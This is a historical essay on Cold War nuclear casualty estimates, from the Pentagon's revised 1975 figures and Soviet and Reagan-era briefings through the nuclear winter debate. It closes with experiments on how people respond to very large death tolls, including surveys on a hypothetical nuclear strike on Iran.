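The Foreign Relations Committee then asked the Office of Technology Assessment to examine the Pentagon's work. The office set up a panel under Jerome Wiesner, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and formerly Kennedy's science adviser. The panel mainly complained that the imagined Soviet attacks "were evidently not designed to maximize destruction" of American missiles and bombers. It asked the Pentagon to change several assumptions and calculate again.

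The Pentagon had assumed that one warhead would explode in the air over each silo. To destroy a silo reliably, an attacker would also explode a second warhead on the ground, and a ground explosion produces far more fallout than one in the air.

The Pentagon had assumed that the Soviets would use one warhead against each bomber base. The panel thought they would more likely use a "pattern attack", exploding several around the base to destroy aircraft that had already taken off.

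The September figures assumed typical August winds. When the Pentagon's analysts tried other months, they found that an attack on silos would kill the most people in March winds. Daugherty and colleagues later compared four months and found that August gave the lowest toll for attacks on silos but the highest for attacks on the other types of target.

The Pentagon had assumed that people in cities knew where their shelters were and that the shelters held supplies for 30 days. Accounts differ on how many people it assumed would be in them. Duffield and von Hippel say it assumed everyone would be, while the physicist Sidney Drell told the Senate in 1975 that it assumed 35 percent, with another 20 percent in home basements. Drell's account is probably more reliable, because he was speaking at the time and gave exact shares.

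Changing only the height of burst can more than triple an estimated death toll. Duffield and von Hippel fitted a curve to the deaths at Hiroshima. At a peak overpressure of *p* pounds per square inch, the chance of being killed is exp[−0.69 × (7.4/*p*)^1.4], or about 9 percent at 3 pounds, 50 percent at 7.4 and 70 percent at 12. Working backwards from the Pentagon's estimate of 300,000 deaths around the bomber bases, they concluded that its analysts must have assumed each one-megaton warhead would explode about 5 km up. At 3 km, more of the people living near a base would be exposed to pressures at which the chance of death rises steeply, and the estimate increases to about a million. The lower burst would also wreck aircraft over a wider area. The Pentagon had therefore assumed that Soviet planners would accept a less effective attack, which would also kill fewer Americans.

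The Pentagon sent its new estimates to the committee on 11 July 1975. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976) reprints them, and they count deaths only:

| Targets | Main assumptions | Targets destroyed | American deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five airlift bases | One 200-kiloton warhead on each | Not given | 70,000 |
| Missile silos | One air burst and one ground burst on each, 550 kilotons | 42 percent | 5.6 million |
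| Missile silos | The same, 3 megatons | 80 percent | 18.3 million |
| Silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | One air burst and one ground burst per silo, pattern attack on bomber bases, good shelter | 60 percent | 3.2 million |
| The same | Two air bursts per silo, no pattern attack, poor shelter | 60 percent | 6.7 million |
| The same | Two ground bursts per silo, pattern attack, very poor shelter | 57 to 60 percent | 16.3 million |

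Later writers give different ranges because they include different attacks from the table. Daugherty and colleagues cite 3.2 to 16.3 million, which covers only the attacks on all three kinds of base. Others include the attacks on silos alone, which reach higher totals because some of them use much larger warheads. Those highest totals are the least realistic. Duffield and von Hippel, who generally thought the Pentagon's figures too low, acknowledged that three megatons was outside the range usually assumed for Soviet multiple warheads. However, they described another attack that would deliver about the same total yield.

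The 3.2 million estimate assumes a more damaging attack than the 6.7 million one, but it has fewer than half the deaths because it also assumes that more people are under cover. Even the smallest attack in the table, with five warheads, has an estimated death toll nearly three times the highest figure Schlesinger had given in March 1974.

### Drell, von Hippel and the defenders of limited options

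Drell, the deputy director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, testified on 18 September 1975 and compared the death tolls with the number of silos destroyed. The attack estimated to kill 800,000 people would have destroyed well under half of the American missiles even if every Soviet missile worked perfectly, and he saw "no practical military value" in it. The attack estimated to destroy 80 percent of the missiles would have killed 18.3 million people and still left the United States with about 210 missiles, as well as its bombers and submarines. A Soviet leader therefore could not choose an attack that had a large military effect but killed few people.

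This was the strongest criticism of Schlesinger's case, because it used the Pentagon's own numbers. Drell said that any effective attack on the missiles would kill "upwards of tens of millions", which was more than the Pentagon's estimates supported. He also argued that once either side had used nuclear weapons, neither could reliably tell how many the other had used or how large they were. He thought the only clear line was between using nuclear weapons and not using them, and he wanted the United States to keep it.

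Frank von Hippel of Princeton and his colleagues revisited the estimates in the 1980s and concluded that planners had nearly always "grossly underestimated" casualties. Some of their evidence is mixed. For an attack with a single one-megaton warhead at each bomber base, counting burns as well as blast raised the estimated deaths around the bases from 300,000 to as much as 1.85 million. But for a pattern attack with smaller warheads exploding at lower altitudes, the heat-based model gave 400,000 deaths and the blast-based model gave 1.6 million.

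Their later work with Daugherty is more useful for judging the Pentagon's estimates. Using the Pentagon's assumptions about radiation and leaving out cancer, they calculated 4.9 million deaths from an attack on the silos, close to the Pentagon's 5.6 million. This showed that the Pentagon's arithmetic was sound, and that the dispute was about the assumptions it had been told to use, including which targets to leave out. The attacks it modeled in 1975 omitted command posts, weapons depots and most naval ports, which is one reason the low end of the Princeton range of 13 to 34 million deaths is near the high end of the Pentagon's.

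Defenders of the new policy mostly did not contest the revised figures. In reply to Drell, the physicists Arthur Broyles and Eugene Wigner argued in 1976 that the deaths were preventable. They calculated that someone who stayed in a shelter for two weeks would escape nearly all the harm from fallout, and estimated that evacuation plans would cost $2.50 a person and blast shelters like those in China $175. Drell had already accepted that shelters could save many lives, but he thought that preparing a whole population to use them would require years of drills and official alarm.

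Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary, told the Joint Committee that the question was mainly about politics and strategy, not physics. He said he could well imagine the Soviets attacking important military targets and sparing cities if they thought war was unavoidable. Payne and Costlow's *Back to the Future* (2023) defends the Foster panel's work, arguing that the old plan gave a president no flexible way to answer a limited attack.

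Schlesinger's comparison with all-out war still holds under the revised estimate. Even 16.3 million deaths is about a sixth of the 95 to 100 million he expected from an all-out attack, and a president facing that choice would want an alternative to the SIOP. But the comparison is relevant only if the war stays limited, and a White House study in January 1972 had found no "reliable evidence" that the Soviets planned to answer a limited attack with a limited one.

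### What the outside review achieved

The review did not change the policy. Nixon had signed the directive and Schlesinger the guidance before the September 1974 briefing, and the same guidance shaped SIOP-5, which took effect about six months after the Pentagon revised its figures. According to a briefing paper from the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library (1975), the White House was telling reporters in June 1975, a month before the revision, that flexibility in using nuclear forces was "not new". Burr's account gives no sign that the new estimates made anyone reconsider.

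The government also did not pay for the shelters that would have made the low estimates more realistic. The Pentagon had begun to justify civil defence as a necessary part of its flexible strategy, yet in 1976 the administration proposed cutting the civil defence budget by about a quarter. The low estimates continued, and the lowest figure in OTA's 1979 range, under 1 percent of the population, assumed an improved shelter programme that would cut everyone's fallout dose by a factor of at least 25.

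The review did change the public record. The committee published the Pentagon's assumptions along with its totals so that outsiders could test them, and Drell and von Hippel both did. Senators John Sparkman and Clifford Case wrote that the panel had led to "substantially improved analyses". At the panel's suggestion, they asked for the broader study that became OTA's 1979 report. Critics of limited war could now cite official numbers, as William Foster, a former head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, did in 1976 when he called the strategy "not only infeasible but dangerous".

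The panel could question an estimate but had no power over the war plan, and it relied on the Pentagon's analysts to redo the calculations. Daugherty and colleagues noted in 1986 that no other congressional committee had pursued the subject in the ten years since the hearings.

The senators had also asked only about Americans killed by Soviet weapons. The figures they forced the government to release were useful for judging whether the Soviets would attack in this way, but did not show how many people the American options would kill. In 2005, Burr reported that the estimates for a full preemptive attack under the plan Nixon inherited were still secret.

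## Leaders alarmed by exercises, films and nuclear winter, 1972 to 1991

Soviet generals calculated death tolls too, and in 1972 they presented one to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. He attended the last of three exercises that the General Staff, which planned Soviet military operations, held on the results of an American first strike. His prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, and his defence minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, were also there. The generals told them that the attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, destroy 85 percent of industry and leave the armed forces with a thousandth of their strength. Radiation in the European part of the country would reach 3,000 roentgens, about six times the dose that American officials assumed would kill half of those exposed.

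The exercise included three launches of missiles with dummy warheads, and Brezhnev had a button to press. General Andrian Danilevich, who was present, remembered that Brezhnev turned pale, that his hand trembled, and that he asked Grechko several times whether this was definitely just an exercise. Danilevich described the scene in a taped interview in September 1992, which appears in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull's *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a contractor's 1995 study for the Pentagon.

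### How reliable the story is

The account of the button rests on the word of Danilevich, who was speaking 20 years after the event. He wrote the summary of the study behind the briefing, so he had good reason to remember the figures and perhaps some reason to exaggerate their effect. His account is consistent with an earlier interview, in 1990, in which he said that Brezhnev trembled in exercises whenever he had to decide about nuclear weapons.

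The interviewers acknowledged that many of the former officers were uncomfortable with the questions and with tape recorders, and that some of the records are summaries written from memory. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) notes that Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely satisfied with it. His doubts seem to have been about its claims for the power of the Soviet arms industry, not about Brezhnev.

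The death toll is believable. According to Burr, a 1967 American interagency report estimated that US retaliation against Soviet cities would kill 81 million people. The figure for the armed forces is harder to believe, because taken literally it would leave a few thousand soldiers out of several million.

### What Soviet planners did next

The General Staff never published Danilevich's summary because it was too damaging to morale, and he said that all the study's results were "buried". Analysts then changed the models to assume that some warheads would fail to explode, others would miss, and fewer would burst on the ground. Any of these assumptions might be reasonable, but together they can shrink the modeled attack quickly. If, hypothetically, a fifth of the warheads fail and a fifth of the rest miss, the attack shrinks by 36 percent. Danilevich said that the changes were meant to soften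 the effect on decision makers, and that the new results made nuclear war look more acceptable until the early or middle 1980s.

American planners had left fire out of their estimates mostly because of organisational habit. If Danilevich is right, Soviet analysts lowered their estimates because the earlier ones had frightened people.

The war plan may even have become more dangerous. Danilevich said that after 1972 planners maximised the share of weapons to be used in a first strike, because they believed that whoever struck first would win. This is hard to reconcile with his 1990 interview, in which he said that the existing plan did not provide for a surprise attack. Other Soviet veterans insisted that a first strike was never part of their doctrine. Burr and Savranskaya distinguish a first strike from preemption, which remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. Danilevich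 may have meant preemption, but he did not say so.

The briefing did not restrain Soviet weapons building either. SALT I, an arms control agreement with the United States, froze Soviet strategic programmes in 1972. When serious building resumed in 1975 and 1976, the main aim was to get ahead of the Americans, and Danilevich said that nobody deciding on the forces considered what would happen if either side used them. Brezhnev's fear made this worse. He hated thinking about military questions, so he left them to the defence minister, who could ask for whatever forces he wanted.

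The clearest effect was probably on Brezhnev's willingness to fight. Danilevich thought the Soviet Union would have used its nuclear weapons if a crisis under Brezhnev's predecessor, Nikita Khrushchev, had gone far enough, but that under Brezhnev there was "a fear and an understanding". The 1972 figures cannot fully explain this change, since a Defence Ministry study had concluded in 1968 that the country could not win a nuclear war even by striking first.

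In 1981 the General Staff itself firmly concluded that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic and would hinder its own military operations. By then it expected that a whole war in Europe might remain conventional. Danilevich's explanation for this, which had little to do with deaths, was that NATO had become more cautious with nuclear weapons in its exercises, probably because the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear strength.

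He also described one case in which an estimate changed a leader's position. In the early 1980s Fidel Castro pressed Moscow to take a harder line with the United States, including possible nuclear strikes. The General Staff explained what the environmental effects of a Soviet attack on the United States would do to Cuba, and Castro's views changed considerably. The estimate concerned Castro's own country, and the danger came from his ally's weapons, so American restraint could not have removed it.

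### Reagan's briefings and "The Day After"

Ronald Reagan had worried about nuclear weapons for years before he became president in 1981, and before his election his advisers had wondered whether he would retaliate if warned of a Soviet attack, so it is hard to know how much any briefing added to his concern. He appears to have received his first full briefing on the SIOP on 26 February 1982. Its outline put the toll of a massive Soviet attack at 80 million Americans if the country had no civil defence, the same number Brezhnev had heard for his own people.

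Reagan's reaction is unknown, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*. Thomas Reed, the aide who arranged the briefings, recalled that Reagan's questions showed he was trying to understand the "incredible consequences" of a nuclear exchange. On 1 March Reagan visited the White House Situation Room for the start of a nuclear exercise called Ivy League and saw a preview in which much of the United States "turned into a sea of red". His diary for that day mentions only work on speeches.

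Seven weeks after the briefing, Reagan declared publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The timing is consistent with his having been shaken by what he heard, but the statement was also useful to his administration, which was sending officials around the country that spring to argue against the Nuclear Freeze campaign, a popular movement to halt the arms race.

Much better evidence of Reagan's feelings comes from his *Diary Entry* (1983). On 10 October 1983 he watched a tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas, and he wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. The Stimson Center's *The Canonical Affirmation* says that about 100 million people saw the film in November, and that probably no television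 programme has done more to make a president and the public aware of nuclear danger.

Two days before the broadcast, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, briefed Reagan on the complete plan for responding to a nuclear attack. Reagan called the briefing "a most sobering experience" in his *Diary Entry* for 18 November. Yet in the same entry he described the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda and recorded a plan to "take it over" and present it as a reason to continue existing policy.

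In the same entry, Reagan came closer to changing course. He wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them it had no such intention, and he had talked to Secretary of State George Shultz about setting up new channels to Moscow. He gave Soviet fear as his reason, and he wrote this before mentioning the briefing. The Joint Chiefs had spent two years on the revised plan in response to a request Reagan made in October 1981, so neither the film nor the 1982 briefing had prompted it.

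A Pentagon war game called Proud Prophet also shocked some of Reagan's senior officials in 1983. Weinberger and Vessey were among the lead players, and they followed the standard policies for a crisis and ended up in a major nuclear war. The strategist Paul Bracken wrote that the first exchanges killed half a billion people and that at least as many more would have died of radiation and starvation. He believed the game moderated the administration's thinking. The National Security Archive is more cautious, because censors have removed most of the report and nobody knows whether Weinberger told Reagan about the game.

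### Why the arms agreements happened

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated intermediate-range missiles from Europe. START I followed in 1991 and reduced the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. These treaties restrained nuclear forces as the casualty estimates of earlier decades never had, so it matters whether Reagan's alarm led to the agreements.

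The dates fit that theory poorly. Reagan announced the "zero option", the proposal at the centre of the INF Treaty, on 18 November 1981, three months before the SIOP briefing and nearly two years before he saw the film. Some officials later said the administration had proposed it expecting the Soviets to refuse.

George Bush, Reagan's successor, credited "peace through strength". Gorbachev and several of his advisers denied that American military power had intimidated them, but Danilevich's testimony partly supports Bush. He said the American Pershing II missiles in Europe made the General Staff rethink its deployments, and that it finally had to accept the zero option "on terms not favorable to us".

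Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that public protest did more. Huge demonstrations in western Europe frightened allied governments, which pressed Washington to negotiate seriously. Congress funded only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration wanted, and Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, recalled that getting the money required "an arms control policy worthy of the name". One senior diplomat told a European campaigner that the zero option had come from her movement's banners, though he chuckled as he said it.

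This explains why the administration kept negotiating better than it explains why it signed. By 1987 the British and West German governments disliked the treaty, and Washington had to press them to accept it. The last steps depended heavily on the two leaders. Reagan had been eager to meet Gorbachev, and in February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that an INF treaty wait for agreement on Reagan's planned missile defences. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* likewise treats Reagan's ambition, Gorbachev's aims and the bureaucratic skill of the negotiator Paul Nitze as essential. Even so, Gorbachev told his colleagues that his concession was a response to world public opinion, which is good evidence for Wittner's argument.

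Another explanation is a war scare. In November 1983 NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and according to some accounts, Soviet leaders feared that it was cover for an attack. McFarlane recalled in 2009 that their reaction was on Reagan's mind that month, as the National Security Archive reports. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, disputes that the scare happened. Using Warsaw Pact archives, he found that the Pact's observers were calm about the exercise and that the Soviet intelligence project said to have raised the alarm was far from operational. Danilevich remembered great tension in 1983 but no war scare in the General Staff. Even if Soviet leaders did not fear an attack, Reagan could have acted because he believed they did.

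Danilevich gave the most direct testimony that calculations of destruction affected the negotiations. By the 1980s, he said, the General Staff had realised that even a first strike that destroyed most American weapons would leave enough of them to finish the Soviet state. The estimated effects of a war on the environment also came to look like the death of civilisation. The military strongly opposed the agreements because it believed the Soviet Union was giving up two to four times as much as it gained, but it felt forced to accept them. His account combines the death toll with the growth of both arsenals, and that growth alone might have been enough to make the military accept the agreements.

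The secret estimates look like a minor cause on the American side. The president already hated nuclear weapons and found a negotiating partner in Gorbachev, while Congress and the protesters pressed him to negotiate. Fear of mass death certainly drove the protesters, but they felt it without seeing the secret estimates.

### The nuclear winter calculation

Until the 1980s, casualty estimates mostly counted people in or near the countries under attack. In December 1983 five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a calculation in *Science* suggesting that smoke from burning cities and forests could darken and chill much of the world, an effect they called "nuclear winter".

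The idea of nuclear winter grew partly out of research on the extinction of the dinosaurs. In 1980 scientists proposed that dust from a meteor impact had blocked the sun and caused the mass extinction, which led others to ask what dust from nuclear explosions would do. Paul Crutzen and John Birks then drew attention to smoke, guessing that a nuclear war might burn a million square kilometres of forest.

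The 1983 study made a chain of estimates, starting from an imagined war. It estimated how much would burn, how much smoke each tonne of fuel would give off, and how high the smoke would rise. It then estimated how much sunlight the smoke would block, how far the land would cool, and how quickly rain and other processes would clear the air. It found near-darkness and freezing temperatures on land for up to several months, almost regardless of which war it assumed.

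The amount of smoke matters greatly because each additional layer blocks a share of the remaining light. In a simplified case, if a certain amount of smoke blocks 90 percent of sunlight, twice as much blocks 99 percent, but a thirtieth as much blocks only about 7 percent. A thirtyfold error in estimating the smoke could therefore mean the difference between predicting a dark sky and predicting a hazy one.

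### How the Pentagon answered

Congress ordered the Defense Department to assess the science and explain what it implied for nuclear strategy, including targeting. Weinberger replied with *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985). It accepted that a major war could cool the northern hemisphere, and it made serious technical criticisms.

Pentagon-funded researchers examined 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, allowing for the vegetation and weather at each. They found that fires there would produce less smoke than the 1983 study had assumed, by a factor of more than 30 in July and almost 300 in January. This correction covered only wildland fires and gave no reason to think that cities would produce less smoke.

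The 1983 model was also limited to one dimension, height, so it had no oceans, which hold a great deal of heat and would moderate the cooling, especially near coasts. The 1983 paper had acknowledged that oceans would reduce the effect. The model also spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere at the start, so temperatures fell too fast. The Pentagon acknowledged that some of the remaining uncertainty could make the effect worse, since sunlight could heat the smoke and lift it to heights where it would last longer.

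Weinberger concluded that nobody could predict the climatic effects "even in gross terms", although government scientists had already tried to. A 1983 study at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, found that a full-scale war would cut the light reaching the ground in the northern hemisphere by 90 percent or more and could cool the continents by up to 30°C. The National Security Archive (2024) publicised the internal study four decades later.

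Weinberger wrote that "the most basic elements of our policy remain sound" even if the effects turned out to be widespread and severe, and he offered missile defence as a way to reduce the danger. Since this conclusion held for every possible result, it did not follow from the uncertainty, and more research could hardly affect it. Sagan told Congress that he would have given the report a D as a student paper, or "maybe a 'C minus'" if he was in a good mood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*. He complained that the Pentagon had used the study to justify its policies instead of reconsidering them.

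Weinberger did have a reasonable argument. He thought that almost nothing mattered more than preventing nuclear war, even before the prospect of nuclear winter, and that deterrence was the way to do it, so a worse war was a reason to strengthen deterrence. But this does not settle where to aim the weapons if deterrence fails. If burning cities could freeze the attacker's own farmland, planners had a new and selfish reason to avoid setting cities on fire.

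Gertler (1985) argued in a RAND paper, *Some policy implications of nuclear winter*, that nuclear winter theory would radically affect targeting. That summer, a consulting firm warned the Pentagon that moving people from cities to the countryside would not necessarily improve their long-term chances of survival (Los Angeles Times, *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*).

There is no public evidence that anyone removed a target because of nuclear winter. Johns Hopkins APL (2023) says the US government has ignored the scientists' warnings. It compares the use of uncertainty to justify inaction with the long delay in acting on climate change. The planners' damage calculation left out fire, so they could not use it to estimate how much smoke a plan would produce.

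Leaders did hear about nuclear winter. In February 1985 Reagan mentioned it when explaining why scientists thought nobody would win a nuclear war, and the physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that Gorbachev had spoken of its effect on him. As in the briefing for Castro, the attacker would be harmed even if the enemy never fired back. Nuclear winter therefore gives a leader a reason to hold back even if he thinks he can disarm the other side and so doesn't fear retaliation.

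### The official inquiries since

Scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. Burr cites a recent projection of 5 billion deaths, far more than any Cold War estimate. In 2025 the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* divided the problem into six stages, from the choice of weapons and targets through fires, smoke and climate to the effects on ecosystems and society, but did not assess fallout. It found major uncertainties and missing data at every stage, and recommended that US agencies support a programme to compare models.

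In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to create an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. The panel is due to report in 2027. Three nuclear-armed states, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, voted against creating it.

The models now include oceans, winds and seasons, but outsiders still know least about the first stage of the calculation, which is how much smoke the attacks would produce. That depends on what the weapons hit, and governments keep their target lists secret.

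### Who could read the war plan

The outline for Reagan's 1982 briefing listed some options that did not exist in practice, and he almost certainly did not know this. It included "withholds", which would let a president exclude certain cities or countries from an attack, and smaller options for limited strikes. Presidents had been asking for these since Kennedy, and Nixon's 1974 directive had made limited options official policy.

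Frank Miller, a Pentagon official who worked on nuclear strategy, later explained that if a president had used the city withhold to spare the cities, the forces would have destroyed them all anyway because of how the target planning staff had defined a "city." The limited options were also flawed, because they were so large that Soviet leaders could not have told one from the start of a major attack.

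Another option was supposed to let the president decide whether to launch missiles on warning of an attack. According to the National Security Archive, the planners considered this decision a military matter, and launch on warning had become virtually automatic. Reagan had no real choice about it until later in the decade.

No casualty estimate could have revealed these faults. If a president had been appalled by the number of people an attack sparing cities would kill and had asked for a lower number, the staff in Omaha could have changed the paperwork without changing what the weapons would hit. Finding the faults required reading the definitions and comparing them with the list of targets, which few civilians could do. The political scientist Peter Feaver has written that the secrecy around targeting hid "serious errors or deviations from national strategy".

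Burr dates the first real civilian influence on nuclear war planning to the mid-1980s, when Pentagon officials gained some control of the process. Weinberger insisted on smaller attacks, and truly limited options became available in the late 1980s. He may have learned from Proud Prophet what the standard plans led to, but nobody has produced a document linking the exercise to his demand. Civilians did not thoroughly review the SIOP until after the Cold War.

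This sequence suggests that authority over the planners did more to change the war plan than leaders' alarm did. Reagan had asked for less harm to civilians early in his presidency, as Carter had before him, and in 1983 he was plainly disturbed by what he saw. But the plan's options began to match his request only when officials with a mandate from the defense secretary could check the planners' work. Eisenhower's experience in 1960 supports the same conclusion, since his adviser inspected the targeting and came home worried, but nobody stayed to make sure it changed.

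Eisenhower, Kennedy, Nixon and Reagan all had the authority to order a different plan, and several of them did. But they lacked a group of civilians with the clearance, time and technical knowledge to check whether the planners had obeyed. Such a group also needs a reason to want less destruction, and a leader's alarm may have helped provide one. Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons was well known, so an official who challenged the planners could expect some sympathy from him.

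The end of the Cold War makes it harder to judge how much the later review achieved by itself. The Warsaw Pact was falling apart, so there was less reason to strike targets in eastern Europe, and both superpowers later made large cuts in their forces. Planners would have had to shorten their lists even if no civilian had questioned them. The limited options of the late 1980s are somewhat better evidence because they came before the Soviet Union collapsed, although relations were already improving.

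The records that could show how much of the change came from the reviewers are still classified. Burr writes that it is unclear whether anyone estimated how many people the revised attacks would kill.

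## Experiments on how people respond to very large death tolls

Brezhnev trembled at an estimate of 80 million dead, but the American officers who produced such estimates every year mostly used them to ask for more weapons. Psychologists have tested how ordinary people respond to numbers like these. Their best-known finding is psychic numbing, in which concern grows proportionally less than the number of victims. Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, has studied it since the 1990s. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had used the term in 1967 for a stronger effect, the loss of all feeling among Hiroshima survivors.

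### The refugee camp experiment

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), an early study of numbing, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues gave 162 students a questionnaire about Rwandan refugees dying of a water-borne disease. In the story, a small country could send a plane with water-purifying equipment that would keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day. The students read eight versions of the story. For each, they rated the benefit of sending the plane from 0 to 8 and said whether it was worth sending.

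The equipment could save the same number of people in every version, but the camp held either 11,000 or 250,000 refugees. The average rating was about 6.5 for the small camps and 4.5 for the large ones. The students chose to send the plane 93 percent of the time when the camp was small and 59 percent when it was large.

The students marked down the large camps just as much when 93 percent of the need for clean water was already met as when almost none of it was. Preferring the small camp might be sensible if scarce water could start a riot in a large one, or if people there were more likely to catch the disease again. But those dangers would be greatest where almost nobody had clean water yet, so they probably don't explain the students' preference. The researchers also left out the 17 percent of students who wrongly thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.

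The students seem to have judged the plane by the proportion of people it would save. The Joint Chiefs reasoned similarly in June 1961, when they objected that purely military targeting would reduce the damage by only a small percentage. Five percent of the Soviet casualties they expected would have been nearly 6 million people. They also had a military reason for rejecting the idea, so numbing may not have affected their decision.

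Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite another set of experiments, in which the perceived size of a war's death toll grew roughly as the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32. (They say that nine times as many deaths seemed about three times as large a toll, but this exponent gives only about two times.) By that rule, 2 million deaths seem only about 2.6 times as large a toll as 100,000, although the number is 20 times as large. If the same curve held for much larger tolls, the 93 million American dead in one of the 1963 war simulations would seem only 13 percent larger than the 63 million in another, although the real difference is 48 percent. But when the researchers gave the same tolls as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, so perceived size grew almost in proportion to the number of deaths.

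Replications also suggest that the wording of the question matters a great deal. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the original studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The result about the water plane was replicated both times. The other study had asked 54 students to compare aid programmes in pairs. Its result was reversed in all three attempts, with people preferring to save a smaller proportion of those at risk.

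### A nuclear strike on Iran

If numbing affects people's judgment, a higher death toll should make them only a little more cautious. The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this more directly in 2015 with a representative sample of Americans, and published the results in 2017. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) describes the mock news article that participants read. In the article, Iran has attacked an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 people, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor. The United States has invaded, the fighting has stalled, and 10,000 American soldiers have died. The president can continue the war and lose another 20,000 soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering.

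One group of survey respondents read that a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and another read that it would kill 2 million. In the first group, 55.6 percent preferred the strike to a ground war, compared with 47.7 percent in the second. About 59 percent of each group said they would approve if the president ordered the strike anyway.

A third group read about conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 people, and 67 percent preferred it to the ground war. Some people therefore objected to nuclear weapons as such, but Sagan and Valentino, in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, still described Americans' commitment to protecting civilians as "shallow". In another version, people could also choose a peace deal that left Iran's supreme leader as a spiritual figure without political power. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear)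 War*, reports that even then 40.3 percent preferred to kill 100,000 people.

Slovic's group has repeated the experiment at least twice. *Virtuous violence from the war room to death row* (Slovic, Mertz and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2019 online survey of 444 Americans. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 2,957 Americans that also varied the number of American soldiers who would die in the ground war.

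| Survey and question | Support if 100,000 civilians die | Support if 2 million die |
|---|---|---|
| Sagan and Valentino, prefer the strike | 55.6% | 47.7% |
| The same, would approve of it | About 59% | About 59% |
| Slovic, Mertz and colleagues, would approve of it | 34.5% | 33.9% |
| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, prefer the strike, no US deaths mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| The same, 40,000 US deaths expected | 50% | 35.9% |

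The later surveys recruited about equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from a paid online panel, so their overall levels of support cannot be compared directly with those in the 2015 survey. The effect of the death toll is easier to compare. Slovic, Mertz and colleagues wrote that support in the 2015 survey did not fall when the toll rose twentyfold. Approval did not fall, but the share who preferred the strike fell by eight percentage points.

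In the 2024 survey, the foreign death toll made little difference to support for a strike until expected American losses reached 8,000. Support for the larger strike then lagged behind support for the smaller one. Many people seem to have compared foreign deaths with American deaths. One wrote that 100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans was acceptable but 2 million was not. The yearly net evaluations had encouraged a similar comparison, since they assessed a war by which side came out better.

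American deaths had a much stronger effect. Support was about 14 percent when the article mentioned no American losses and more than 20 percent when it mentioned just 100. This is consistent with Kennedy's reaction to the American death tolls in the 1963 report.

Numbing also doesn't explain why some people wanted the larger strike. After seeing both options together, 45 people switched from the strike that would kill 100,000 people to the one that would kill 2 million. Many of those who chose the larger strike wanted to punish Iran. People who held five or more of eight punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to favour a nuclear strike as those who held one or none.

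### A smaller strike beside a larger one

Later in the 2024 survey, everyone chose among the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger strike. Among people who had first considered only the larger strike, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 percent, mostly for the smaller strike. Part of that increase came from people who would accept 100,000 deaths but not 2 million, which is a kind of caution.

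But people who had started with the smaller strike faced the same three choices, and only 32.2 percent of them wanted either strike. Thinking first about 2 million deaths seems to have made people about eight points more willing to use a nuclear weapon at all. One of them described the smaller strike as "kind of like a bargain". A few people (59) who had at first wanted a strike chose the ground war once they saw both strikes.

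Kaysen had granted that having a plan for a small nuclear attack might make a president more likely to use it. This is some evidence that he was right, because almost any attack would have looked moderate compared with SIOP-62.

### Information about nuclear winter

Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with in these scenarios. Sagan told Washington Monthly that he would not apply the findings directly to North Korea, which has them. Paul Ingram of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) asked people about a danger that would affect them too.

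Ingram's online poll covered 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States, according to ScienceAlert. All of them read fictional news reports of a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine and said whether they supported nuclear retaliation. CSER's *Public Awareness of Nuclear Winter and Implications for Escalation Control* (2023) reports that half of them first spent a minute looking at infographics about nuclear winter.

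Support for retaliation was 16 percent lower among the Americans who saw the infographics and 13 percent lower among the British, according to IFLScience's *We Are Not Frightened Enough*. These must be relative falls, because only about a fifth of people supported retaliation, so the actual difference was about three percentage points. With roughly 750 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of that size in one country, but a fall in both countries is stronger evidence of an effect. Support fell by about a third among US Democrats and British Conservatives, whose parties were in government, but those groups were even smaller.

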